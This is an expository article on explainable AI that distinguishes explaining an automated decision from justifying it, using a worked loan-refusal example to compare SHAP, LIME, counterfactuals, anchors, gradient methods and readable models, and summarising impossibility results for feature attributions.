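# Explaining and justifying individual AI decisions: what explainability methods can and cannot establish

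## Explaining a decision and justifying it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers were already working on explanation for expert systems, an earlier kind of AI program, more than three decades ago, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) describes the present field as a revival of that effort. According to *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026), the label dates from 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, called for proposals under that name. Banks, hospitals and public agencies now use systems that nobody wrote rule by rule, and the people affected tend to ask both what led to a decision, which calls for an explanation, and whether it was right, which calls for a justification.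 Much of the argument over XAI concerns how far an explanation can also serve as a justification.

### A refused loan

A person applies to a lender for a consumer loan. The lender runs her details through a model, which returns a default risk of 0.90, meaning an estimated 90 percent chance that she will fail to repay. The lender refuses every application with a risk above 0.70, so it refuses hers. She has a low income, and she recently defaulted on another loan. (The case is invented, along the lines of the credit-scoring example that Tajouri and colleagues use.)

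The model is a mathematical function that turns facts about an applicant (features) into a number (the score). The cut-off of 0.70 is the threshold. The developers fitted the function to training data instead of writing it by hand. The training data are records of past borrowers whose repayment history the lender already knows. The developers adjusted the function's internal numbers (its parameters) until the scores matched what those borrowers went on to do. They then checked the model on test data, which are records of other past borrowers that they had kept out of the fitting.

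The refusal depends on both the model's score and the lender's threshold, which is a policy about how many good borrowers to turn away in order to avoid bad ones. Even a complete explanation of why the applicant scored 0.90 would not explain why the threshold is 0.70. As Tajouri and colleagues observe, an applicant who learns that her income fell below a required level may still want to know who set that level and why.

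Some models are easy to read. A logistic regression, the traditional tool of credit scoring, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, so an analyst can see how much a missed payment affects the result. A modern neural network passes the features through many layers of such operations. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) describes internal states made up of millions of interdependent values; the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, a report on a 2022 panel discussion, puts the parameters of some systems in the billions. The lender's engineers could print every one of them and still not know why this applicant scored 0.90. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* defines opacity as people's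 incomplete knowledge of the internal factors behind a decision, owing to the system's computational complexity. Trade secrecy can also keep people from knowing how a much simpler model reached its decision. Post-hoc explanation methods leave the complex model as it is and use a separate procedure, after training, to produce an account of its output.

### Two kinds of reason

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, define explanations as the actual reasons for a decision and justifications as good reasons for it. Other writers define the terms slightly differently. Miller allows that a justification may show why a decision is good without describing the process that led to it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which takes its definitions from legal scholarship, treats an explanation (the main factors behind the decision) as one part of a justification,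 which must also show why the decision is right and just. Under that definition, a lender that misreports the main factors behind its model's refusal of a loan has not justified the refusal, even if its other reasons are good.

Tajouri and colleagues tie justification to reasons that the affected person can find reasonable. They acknowledge a problem with this, using the example of a company whose automated filter rejects every job applicant living outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company can answer that it hires locally to support the local economy, and many people would accept that, although the address requirement may serve to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse candidates. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a decision is right. A stricter definition is more useful for judging AI decisions, in which a justification consists of considerations that make the decision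 right, regardless of who finds them persuasive.

Both definitions rest on a distinction from the philosophy of action. A normative reason is, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. A motivating reason is one for which somebody acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be the minister's motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The normative reason would be just as strong, but it would have played no part in her decision.

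Applying this to software takes some care, since a credit model presumably has no motives. The encyclopedia describes a further category, reasons that explain an action without favouring it or having motivated anyone, and a model's inner workings arguably belong there. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises the question of whether AI explanations should follow the pattern of motivating or of merely explanatory reasons in humans. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, keep the word "motivating", which does little harm as long as readers don't take it to imply a mental state. In this sense, a model's motivating reason is whatever produced the output.

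Normative reasons vary in weight. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, but if it will embarrass someone, that is a reason not to, which may outweigh the humour. A relevant criterion is a consideration that ought to count for or against a decision by the standards of that decision. Low income is a relevant criterion in lending, even though a large, secure inheritance might outweigh it.

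The standards for justifying a decision sometimes come from law. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points to the European Union's Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on "relevant and accurate information" about the borrower's income, spending and wider finances. He reads this wording as a guard against proxies for race or gender, meaning measured features that stand in for them. Researchers have built credit scores from applicants' social networks, for example, and such data can act as a proxy. A proxy may predict repayment quite well, but predictive accuracy alone does not decide whether a lender ought to use it.

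### How the two come apart

Freiesleben and König credit the philosopher Maya Krishnan with observing that some explanations do not justify a decision and some justifications do not explain it. The loan example can illustrate both cases.

Suppose first that the lender used an older version of its application form during a recession. Loans made on that form failed more often because of the recession, and the model learned to use the form's code number, which was in the training data, to predict default. Our applicant filled in an old copy of the form, and this pushed her score to 0.90. Deleting her income and her earlier default from the file would hardly change the score. The form code is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no bearing on whether this person will repay. Suppose also that she would in fact have defaulted. Then the refusal was correct,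 and the lender can cite her income and earlier default as respectable reasons for it, though neither had much effect on the score. The encyclopedia gives a close parallel, in which a man glances at a stopped clock, concludes that it is five o'clock, and is right by luck. The model would wrongly refuse the next applicant who used an old form but had a good salary and a clean record.

Babic and colleagues hold that normative reasons alone are enough to justify a decision, a view other philosophers dispute. Even on this view, learning how a system works can destroy trust in it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent procedure for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper factors, then cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Because the procedure is transparent, everyone can see that it is arbitrary.

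Now take the opposite case. The model really did rely on the low income and the recent default. An explanation lists those two features with the right weights, so it is faithful, in the sense that it matches what the model computed. The refusal can still be wrong, and in more than one way. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, supply definitions that separate the possibilities. Restated for default risk, let *y* be 1 if the applicant would default and 0 if she would repay. Let *x* be her true features, and *p*(*x*) the true probability of default for people with those features. The lender has neither of the last two. It has recorded features *x̃* and a model's estimate *p̂*. That gives three rules:

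- correct by the outcome: refuse if *y* = 1
- correct on the evidence: refuse if *p*(*x*) > 0.70
- what the lender actually does: refuse if *p̂*(*x̃*) > 0.70

The third can differ from the second because the model estimates badly or because the record is false. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of public records that belong to a different person with the same name. If our applicant's "recent default" belongs to someone else with that name, a faithful explanation will still correctly attribute the score to the default.

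A decision can be correct on the evidence but wrong by the outcome, even when the model and record are perfect. If the true risk of default for applicants like her is exactly 0.90, the evidence supports refusing all of them, though about ten in every hundred would have repaid. Nobody will find out which ten, because refused applicants have no loan to repay.

Both senses of "correct" take the lender's aims as given. A critic might accept every number and still object that 0.70 is too low a threshold for rejecting applicants. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the choice of threshold an ethical decision for this reason, though they limit their analysis to disputes about evidence.

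### Four claims

People who say that an explanation "shows why" the lender refused the loan may have any of four different claims in mind.

| Claim | In the loan case | What it takes to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds to a feature in general | Across applicants, a recent default tends to raise the score | Facts about the model |
| This output depended on the feature | The recent default raised this applicant's score | Facts about the model, applied to her recorded data and a comparison case |
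| The feature is a relevant criterion | A recent default ought to count against lending | A standard of what ought to count, often with facts about the world |
| The decision is correct | The lender was right to refuse her | Facts about the world, and a standard of correctness |

The first two are easy to confuse. In Górski's example, a model puts half its weight on income overall, but credit history decides one particular case. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn against the reverse inference, because an account of one decision covers only the segment of the model relevant to that case and so gives no evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy.

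The second claim also contains a hidden comparison. Miller's survey of the psychology of explanation found that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. "Her score depended on the recent default" might mean compared with a spotless record, a default ten years ago, or the average applicant, and the answer can differ for each.

Inspecting the model cannot establish the third claim. The claim can be partly factual. If the lender's standard is "whatever predicts repayment", repayment data will show whether a recent default qualifies. Under a narrower standard, such as the directive's, a feature could predict repayment well and still not belong in the assessment.

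The first three claims also do not establish the fourth, even together. The model may respond to recent defaults both in general and in this case, and a lender may be right to consider them, but the refusal may still be wrong because the record is false or because something outside the model's features outweighs it. Tajouri and colleagues imagine an applicant whose defaults came from a short illness and who has since repaid every debt on time. Conversely, the decision in the old-form case was correct but rested on an irrelevant feature.

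### Who needs which claim

Mittelstadt and colleagues list two questions that a person subject to a decision might ask: whether the system is treating her fairly, and what she could do differently next time. An applicant who asks the second question accepts the refusal and wants to avoid another. She needs the claim about her own output, but she also needs to know whether any change within her power would bring her score down to 0.70. If none would, it is true but useless to tell her that a past default counted against her. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) reports this problem even for fully readable rule systems, where an explanation can be faithful to the rules and still not show the applicant how to change the outcome. An applicant who thinks the refusal was a mistake needs evidence against the third or fourth claim.

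When a system flags a scan, the doctor mostly needs to know whether the fourth claim is true, that is, whether this patient has disease. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, doctors and patients often want to know that a model has passed adequate tests and behaves reliably, much as they take medicines without understanding the biochemistry. *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues that a professional who must answer for a decision also needs an explanation of the system's recommendation, and it concentrates on cases where the professional and the system disagree. That seems right, at least for those cases. A good track record shows that the system is usually correct, but this is of limited help when the doctor has specific grounds for thinking it has misread this scan. Knowing what the flag depended on might show her whether the model missed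 those grounds.

An auditor works across many cases, so the first claim matters most, together with the third. The auditor needs to know whether the model responds to postcode and whether it should. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses "justification" for the wider question of whether anyone should use the model at all, for the whole population it affects. It sensibly argues that developers and deciding authorities should have to show that the model is reliable, because applicants lack the statistical expertise to do so.

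A court may need the second claim when the legal question is whether a forbidden ground played a part, but it will usually want the third and fourth as well, judged by legal standards. Górski compares the lender with a judge who has heard an expert witness. The judge may follow the expert, but cannot write a judgment that merely records that an expert has decided. Górski likewise expects a bank that relies on a credit score to give the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument connecting them to the refusal.

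## How post-hoc methods explain a single decision

The engineers behind the refused loan cannot tell how their model produces a score by inspecting it, but they can run it on the applicant's file and on altered copies, and record each score. Many post-hoc methods need only this kind of access, because they work by summarising how the output changes when the case is altered. The best-known of these methods give local explanations, which concern one output for one case.

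Suppose, for simplicity, that only the applicant's low income and recent default affect her score. The engineers start with a comparison applicant who has neither, then add one or both.

| Application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income, no recent default | 0.40 | accept |
| Low income, no recent default | 0.50 | accept |
| Ordinary income, recent default | 0.60 | accept |
| Low income and recent default | 0.90 | refuse |

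Low income alone adds 0.10, and the default alone adds 0.20. Together they add 0.50, which is 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects. Much of the difference between the methods comes from how they treat that extra 0.20.

### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a feature attribution method, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In the loan case, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a baseline, the reference case or population the method compares her with.

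An analyst starts from the baseline applicant and gives her our applicant's facts one at a time. If income goes first, it raises the score from 0.40 to 0.50, and the default then raises it by a further 0.40. If the default goes first, it adds 0.20 and the income then adds 0.30. The order makes a difference, so SHAP averages over both orders:

- income: (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20
- recent default: (0.40 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.30

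The attributions sum to 0.50, exactly the gap between 0.90 and 0.40. Each feature has received half of the extra 0.20.

For *d* features, the attribution to feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* have the applicant's values, so the second bracket is the change in score from adding feature *i*. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two features, this share is always one half.

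Changing the baseline changes the attributions, even though the model, the applicant and her score stay the same. If the baseline is an applicant who also has a low income but has no recent default (score 0.50), income gets 0 and the default gets 0.40. If it is an applicant with an ordinary income and a recent default (score 0.60), income gets 0.30 and the default gets 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar example and conclude that both sets of numbers are valid because they answer different comparison questions. A list of attributions is therefore close to meaningless without its baseline.

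In practice the baseline is often a whole population, and SHAP averages over its members. If half of them resemble the original comparison applicant and half have low incomes with clean records, income gets 0.10 and the default gets 0.35. A lender that didn't want to draw attention to income could pick a reference population of low earners and still report accurate numbers.

The analyst must also decide how to represent a missing feature, since most models cannot score a form with a blank in it. One option fills the blank with values from the reference population, regardless of the applicant's other features. Another uses values only from people who share the features already known. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are statistically independent. If most people with a recent default also have low incomes, the second option fills in mostly low incomes once the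 default is known, so then adding the applicant's own low income changes the score less. The first option avoids this but can create applications that no real person would submit.

The number of feature sets doubles with every extra feature and passes a million at twenty, so software usually samples some of them, although a faster exact method exists for models made of decision trees. Analysts also combine SHAP values across cases. Tajouri and colleagues describe averaging a feature's absolute SHAP values over many applicants. This average measures how much the feature affects the model's scores in general, but not whether it raised or lowered them.

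### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a small, readable model that imitates the black box in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure, which for the loan would go as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the application by replacing some of its facts.
2. Run every copy through the black box and record the scores.
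3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the real application.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted scores, and report its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) × [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) ]² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the black box, *z* is an altered copy of the input, *π*(*z*) weights *z* by its closeness to the original, and Ω(*g*) penalizes the complexity of *g*, typically by capping the number of features.

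The four applications in the table can serve as the copies, with a weight of 1 for the real one, 0.5 for each one with a single fact replaced, and 0.1 for the one with both replaced. The best-fitting linear model then has coefficients of 0.26 for income and 0.36 for the default. With equal weights, the coefficients would be 0.20 and 0.30, the same as SHAP's values. No linear model can reproduce the extra 0.20, so any fit will have errors, and the weights determine where they fall. With the unequal weights, they fall mostly on the distant comparison applicant, for whom the linear model predicts about 0.27 instead of 0.40.

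The loan file does not determine how quickly the weights should fall with distance. Lundberg and Lee derived a weighting that makes the regression return Shapley values, and noted that LIME's settings are heuristic. LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same application can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in how LIME fits its model.

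LIME's copies need not use the same features as the black box. For text, LIME removes words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, almost always in the atheism group. LIME supplied the list of words, but people had to recognise that a header word has nothing to do with religion. For images, LIME greys out patches, so it cannot reveal, for example, that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint.

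### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, usually as close as possible to the original, for which the model would have decided differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. For our lender, the problem is to find the altered application *x′* that makes

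*d*(*x*, *x′*) as small as possible, subject to *f*(*x′*) ≤ 0.70

where *x* is the real application and *d* measures the distance between the two. Wachter and colleagues solve a softer version. They choose a target score *y′* and minimise *λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*), raising *λ* until the score is close enough to the target.

Either of two changes alone would bring our applicant's score under the threshold and get her the loan. She would score 0.60 with an ordinary income and the default still on file, and 0.50 with the low income but no default. These scores cannot be worked out from the attributions of 0.20 and 0.30. For example, subtracting income's 0.20 from her score of 0.90 gives 0.70, but the model returns 0.60 when her income is ordinary.

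A stricter model might give 0.75 for a low income alone and 0.85 for a recent default alone, with 0.40 for neither and 0.90 for both, as before. SHAP again attributes 0.20 to income and 0.30 to the default. But under the stricter model, an applicant with both problems would still be refused after fixing only one. Someone deciding whether to look for better-paid work would need to know which model she faced, but the attributions are the same for both.

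Counterfactuals depend heavily on the distance measure. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. They tested it on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, looking for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an unscaled distance and race restricted to its two recorded values, the search mostly changed earlier grades and produced a grade average of −1.6 for one student. With the scaled distance, it kept earlier grades the same and changed the exam score.

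In that test, the counterfactuals for Black students also changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual of this kind that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to get a different result. Likewise, if the lender tells our applicant only about her default, she cannot infer that her income made no difference.

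A search may also stop before finding the nearest case. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call any altered input that gets a different decision a "weak" counterfactual, and the closest such input a "strong" one. Both are true of the model, and the lender can verify either by running the altered application. But both hold all other inputs fixed. In practice, a higher income may come with a new job, and a short time in that job might push the score back up.

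### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that almost guarantees the model's decision when it applies, whatever the other features are. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) judge a rule by its precision and coverage. Precision is how often the model makes the same decision when the original case is altered but still satisfies the rule. Coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies. The researchers require a precision of at least 0.95 with high probability, and prefer the qualifying rule with the most coverage.

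The basic search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Suppose it first tries "recent default" on our applicant. Some copies that satisfy this rule have ordinary incomes, and the model scores these at 0.60 and accepts them. If two thirds of the reference population have ordinary incomes, the precision is one third. After adding "low income", every copy scores 0.90 and the precision is 1. If four applicants in a hundred meet both conditions, the coverage is 0.04. For the stricter model, "recent default" would be an anchor by itself.

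Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a model of 400 decision trees that predicted whether loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. A FICO score (a standard American credit score) of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For one applicant with a score between 649 and 699, the rule for a good loan also needed a condition on the amount borrowed.

Some anchors are absurd, which is useful because it can expose faults in the model. One system that answered questions about a photograph had the single word "What" as an anchor, and it replied "dog" even when asked about a toenail in a flowchart. But an anchor's precision depends on which altered cases the analyst samples, so a rule that holds for 95 percent of them may hold much less often among real applicants.

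### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

If engineers have access to a neural network's internal calculations, they can compute gradients instead of testing copies one by one. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to make saliency maps for images. They computed the gradient of the network's score for a label, such as "dog", with respect to each pixel. For each pixel, they took the largest gradient across the colour channels, ignoring sign, and displayed it as brightness. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. *Grad-CAM* (2016) produces a coarser heat map from gradients at the network's final convolutional layer, a late stage of processing that still preserves position in the image.

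Sensitivity to a small change is a different thing from contribution. Suppose a credit score climbs with the first missed payment and then levels off. For someone with two missed payments the gradient is zero, although the missed payments did raise her score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a mathematical example of this kind to argue against plain gradients. Their alternative, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the actual input *x* and accumulates the gradients on the way:

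attribution to feature *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*α*

*F* is the network's output, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the loan example, *a* goes from 0 to 1 as the income falls, and *b* goes from 0 to 1 as the default appears. The function *F* = 0.40 + 0.10*a* + 0.20*b* + 0.20*ab* joins the four scores smoothly. The gradient for income is 0.10 + 0.20*b*, which rises from 0.10 to 0.30 along the line and averages 0.20. The gradient for the default rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and averages 0.30. These averages match the SHAP values and also sum to 0.50.

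The two methods agree here because the formula is simple, but they can differ on other models. If a model returns the smaller of two inputs, and these are 1 and 3 against a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input while the Shapley method splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, observe that the field still has no consensus on what makes an attribution correct. In the loan example, the straight line that integrated gradients follows from the baseline also passes through impossible inputs, such as half a recent default.

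Integrated gradients suits images better, and the usual baseline for an image is an all-black picture. The formula multiplies each pixel's gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero. That could mislead a doctor if the sign of disease on a scan is a dark area.

Heat maps for different labels can also look essentially the same. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of two maps of one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it contains a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it contains a transverse flute. A map can show the doctor which part of the scan affected the output, but she still has to find out whether the network picked up a tumour there or a mark left by the equipment.

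### Models simple enough to read

Rudin recommends building models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes. In the two-feature loan model, the output starts at 0.40 and rises by 0.10 for a low income, 0.20 for a recent default, and another 0.20 if both apply. This rule includes everything the other methods found, including the interaction that SHAP split equally between the two features and LIME could not fit. The problem of choosing a baseline and dividing up the interaction would return only if someone asked for income's "contribution" as a single number.

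Her main example comes from criminal justice. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in American courts, takes more than 130 factors. A machine-learning algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list and COMPAS had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. With the list, a defendant can check the calculation, and a judge can see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. They can also see that being male counts against an 18-year-old.

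Rudin argues that, contrary to a common belief, a model can be readable without being less accurate when its data has meaningful features, such as income or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped her team correct the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

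She also argues that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. This is a strong objection to LIME-style imitations, which can match a model's outputs while using different features. Since age and criminal history correlate with race in her data, an imitation might predict arrests from race even if the original model never used race. The objection has less force against a counterfactual, which is a single checkable statement about the model rather than an imitation of it.

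Rudin considers a rule that would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) attributes to her a version in which the organisation would have to prove that no such model exists, which would rule out nearly all black boxes. Her milder proposal would only require organisations to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

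The usual reply concerns images and text. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues write that almost no readable rule-based system suits such data, because the number of possible features is so large. A rule about a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* makes the broader claim that readable models cannot adequately handle many real problems, and cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average outcomes, even if it is opaque. Rudin answers that designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for instance by having them base their decisions on similar past cases. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and that readable models take more expertise and computation even for ordinary tables of data.

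Her case is therefore strongest for the loan and weakest for the scan. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists several kinds of readable model that appear to avoid the supposed trade-off in credit scoring. A lender with a table of incomes and repayment records should at least have to show what it gains by using a black box, whereas a hospital may have only post-hoc methods to choose from.

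### The methods compared

All of these outputs describe the model, so they are evidence only about whether the model responds to a feature in general or whether this output depended on that feature.

| Method | Output | Choices the analyst must make | What it literally supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A number for each feature | Baseline; how to fill in absent features; how many combinations to sample | Averaged over all orders of adding the applicant's facts to the baseline, this feature changed the score by this much |
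| LIME | Coefficients of a small linear model | How to alter the case; how fast weights fall with distance; how many features to keep | Among these weighted copies, this linear model comes closest to the black box's scores |
| Counterfactual explanation | An altered application | Distance measure; which features may change; target score | With these changes and no others, the model would have decided differently |
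| Anchor | A rule with its precision and coverage | Which altered cases to sample; required precision | When the rule holds, the model nearly always gives this decision in the sampled cases |
| Saliency map | A brightness for each pixel | Which label's score to examine; how to combine colours | A slight change to the bright pixels would move this score most |
| Integrated gradients | A number for each feature or pixel | Baseline; path from baseline to input; number of steps | Along this path, changes in this feature account for this much of the change in output |
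| Readable model | The model itself | Made when building it: which features to allow; how simple it must be | How the model responds in general, and how it reached this score |

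## Mathematical proofs of what explanations leave open

An attribution compares a model's output for one case with its output for a baseline, but people who read attributions usually want to know how the output would change if one detail of the case changed. Our loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would lower her score, and a doctor may want to know whether a network would still flag the scan without the mark left by the equipment. Several proofs show that, for many kinds of model, an explanation does not settle such questions, even when the software computes it perfectly and the lender reports it honestly.

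### Small changes to a case

Suppose a model has a single feature, *x*, and its output is

*f*(*x*) = 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2π*x*)

The case to explain is *x* = 1 and the baseline is *x* = 0. The output is 0.5 at both, so SHAP and integrated gradients both give the feature an attribution of 0. The feature still makes a difference to this case, because raising *x* to 1.05 raises the output to about 0.62, and lowering it to 0.95 reduces the output to about 0.38.

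Other models get the same attribution, including one that returns 0.5 for every input and another, 0.5 − 0.4 sin(2π*x*), whose output falls to 0.38 when *x* rises to 1.05. An attribution of 0 is correct for all of these models because each gives the same output at 0 and 1, but the reader can't infer from it whether a small increase in *x* would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients have both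 properties, which researchers often cite as a reason to trust these methods.

In the theorem, the reader of an attribution carries out a statistical test. She has two hypotheses about the model near the case, for instance that the score falls when income rises a little, and that it climbs. She uses the attribution to decide whether to reject the first. Specificity is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate both for the least favourable model that fits each hypothesis. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, while always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1, so the sum is 1 in both cases. According to the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear attribution can achieve a higher sum.

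The proof assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the range the reader is asking about, which a single training example can supply. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Because the attribution depends on outputs at the baseline, changing a model far from the case can give it any attribution without changing its behaviour nearby. In the one-feature example, the attribution is *f*(1) − *f*(0), so setting *f*(0) to 0.2 less than *f*(1) produces an attribution of 0.2, whatever the curve's shape around 1. A model whose output rises near the case can therefore have the same attribution as one whose output falls, and a test that uses only the attribution cannot distinguish them.

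Researchers have drawn the conclusion that these proofs rule out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who studied eligibility rules for cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's overall survival measure.

Plain gradients do better at this task. In the example, the gradient at *x* = 1 is about 2.51. For a step of 0.05, it predicts a rise of 0.126, and the actual rise is 0.124. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always separate sensitive from insensitive features if the change is small enough. The guarantee does not hold for larger changes. For a step of 0.5, the same gradient predicts a rise of 1.26, but the output returns to exactly 0.5.

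### Narrowing down the possible models

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation gives its recipient any information about the model beyond the output it explains. They assume she knows the model's class, such as decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Once she sees the output for her own case, she can rule out every model in the class that would have given a different one. The explanation is informative if it also narrows the possible outputs for other cases. More exactly, there must be a positive probability that, for a random sample of other cases, the explanation rules out some pattern of outputs that was possible before it.

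In the loan example, the applicant scores 0.90, and SHAP attributes 0.20 to her income and 0.30 to her default. It follows that the baseline applicant scores 0.40, and that someone with only a recent default scores 0.10 more than someone with only a low income. The explanation is therefore informative, since it rules out a model that scores both of these people at 0.60. But SHAP gives identical attributions for the original loan model, which would accept both people, and the stricter one, which would refuse them. An explanation can therefore be informative without answering the applicant's question.

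Many explanations fail to clear it when the features are continuous and the model can be arbitrarily complex. Günther and colleagues obtain these results:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slope; all polynomials | Functions with a limited slope that cannot change abruptly; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
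| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of such trees with one feature each | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if precision is below 1 | Trees of limited depth; trees of any depth, if precision is exactly 1 |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth, continuous functions and differentiable functions, if a closer counterfactual may exist | Trees of limited depth; all the functions on the left, if no closer counterfactual exists |

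The negative results are all proved the same way. For any finite set of other cases and any choice of outputs for them, a sufficiently flexible model can produce those outputs and still match the explanation, because its output can change as needed between the cases. For example, the function 0.5 + 0.001 sin(5000(*x* − 1)) has a gradient of 5 at *x* = 1, which suggests that a step of 0.05 would add 0.25, but the output always stays between 0.499 and 0.501.

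SHAP is harder to fool because it uses outputs far from the case. But the version in the theorem uses only the average output and the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the case. If income is measured on a continuous scale, nobody in a random sample of other people will have exactly the applicant's income. A deep tree can put the inputs that share a value with the applicant into slices so thin that nobody in the sample falls inside them. The result holds even for sums of one-feature functions, which are usually considered SHAP's best case because SHAP recovers each function's contribution exactly. The result is less worrying for the yes-or-no questions on a loan form, where many applicants share the same answer.

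An anchor with a precision of 0.95 permits exceptions in 5 percent of the cases it covers, and with a flexible model those exceptions can be whichever cases the reader asks about. Only a precision of exactly 1 rules out exceptions. A counterfactual that may not be the closest one shows the decision for only one altered application, so the model might still refuse an applicant with one pound more. If the lender can guarantee that no closer counterfactual exists, the applicant learns that every smaller change would also have led to a refusal. Search software rarely offers this guarantee.

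Explanations leave less open when a decision tree is shallow. A tree with at most three yes-or-no questions per applicant sorts everyone into at most eight groups, so each fact about one group limits how the tree can treat the rest.

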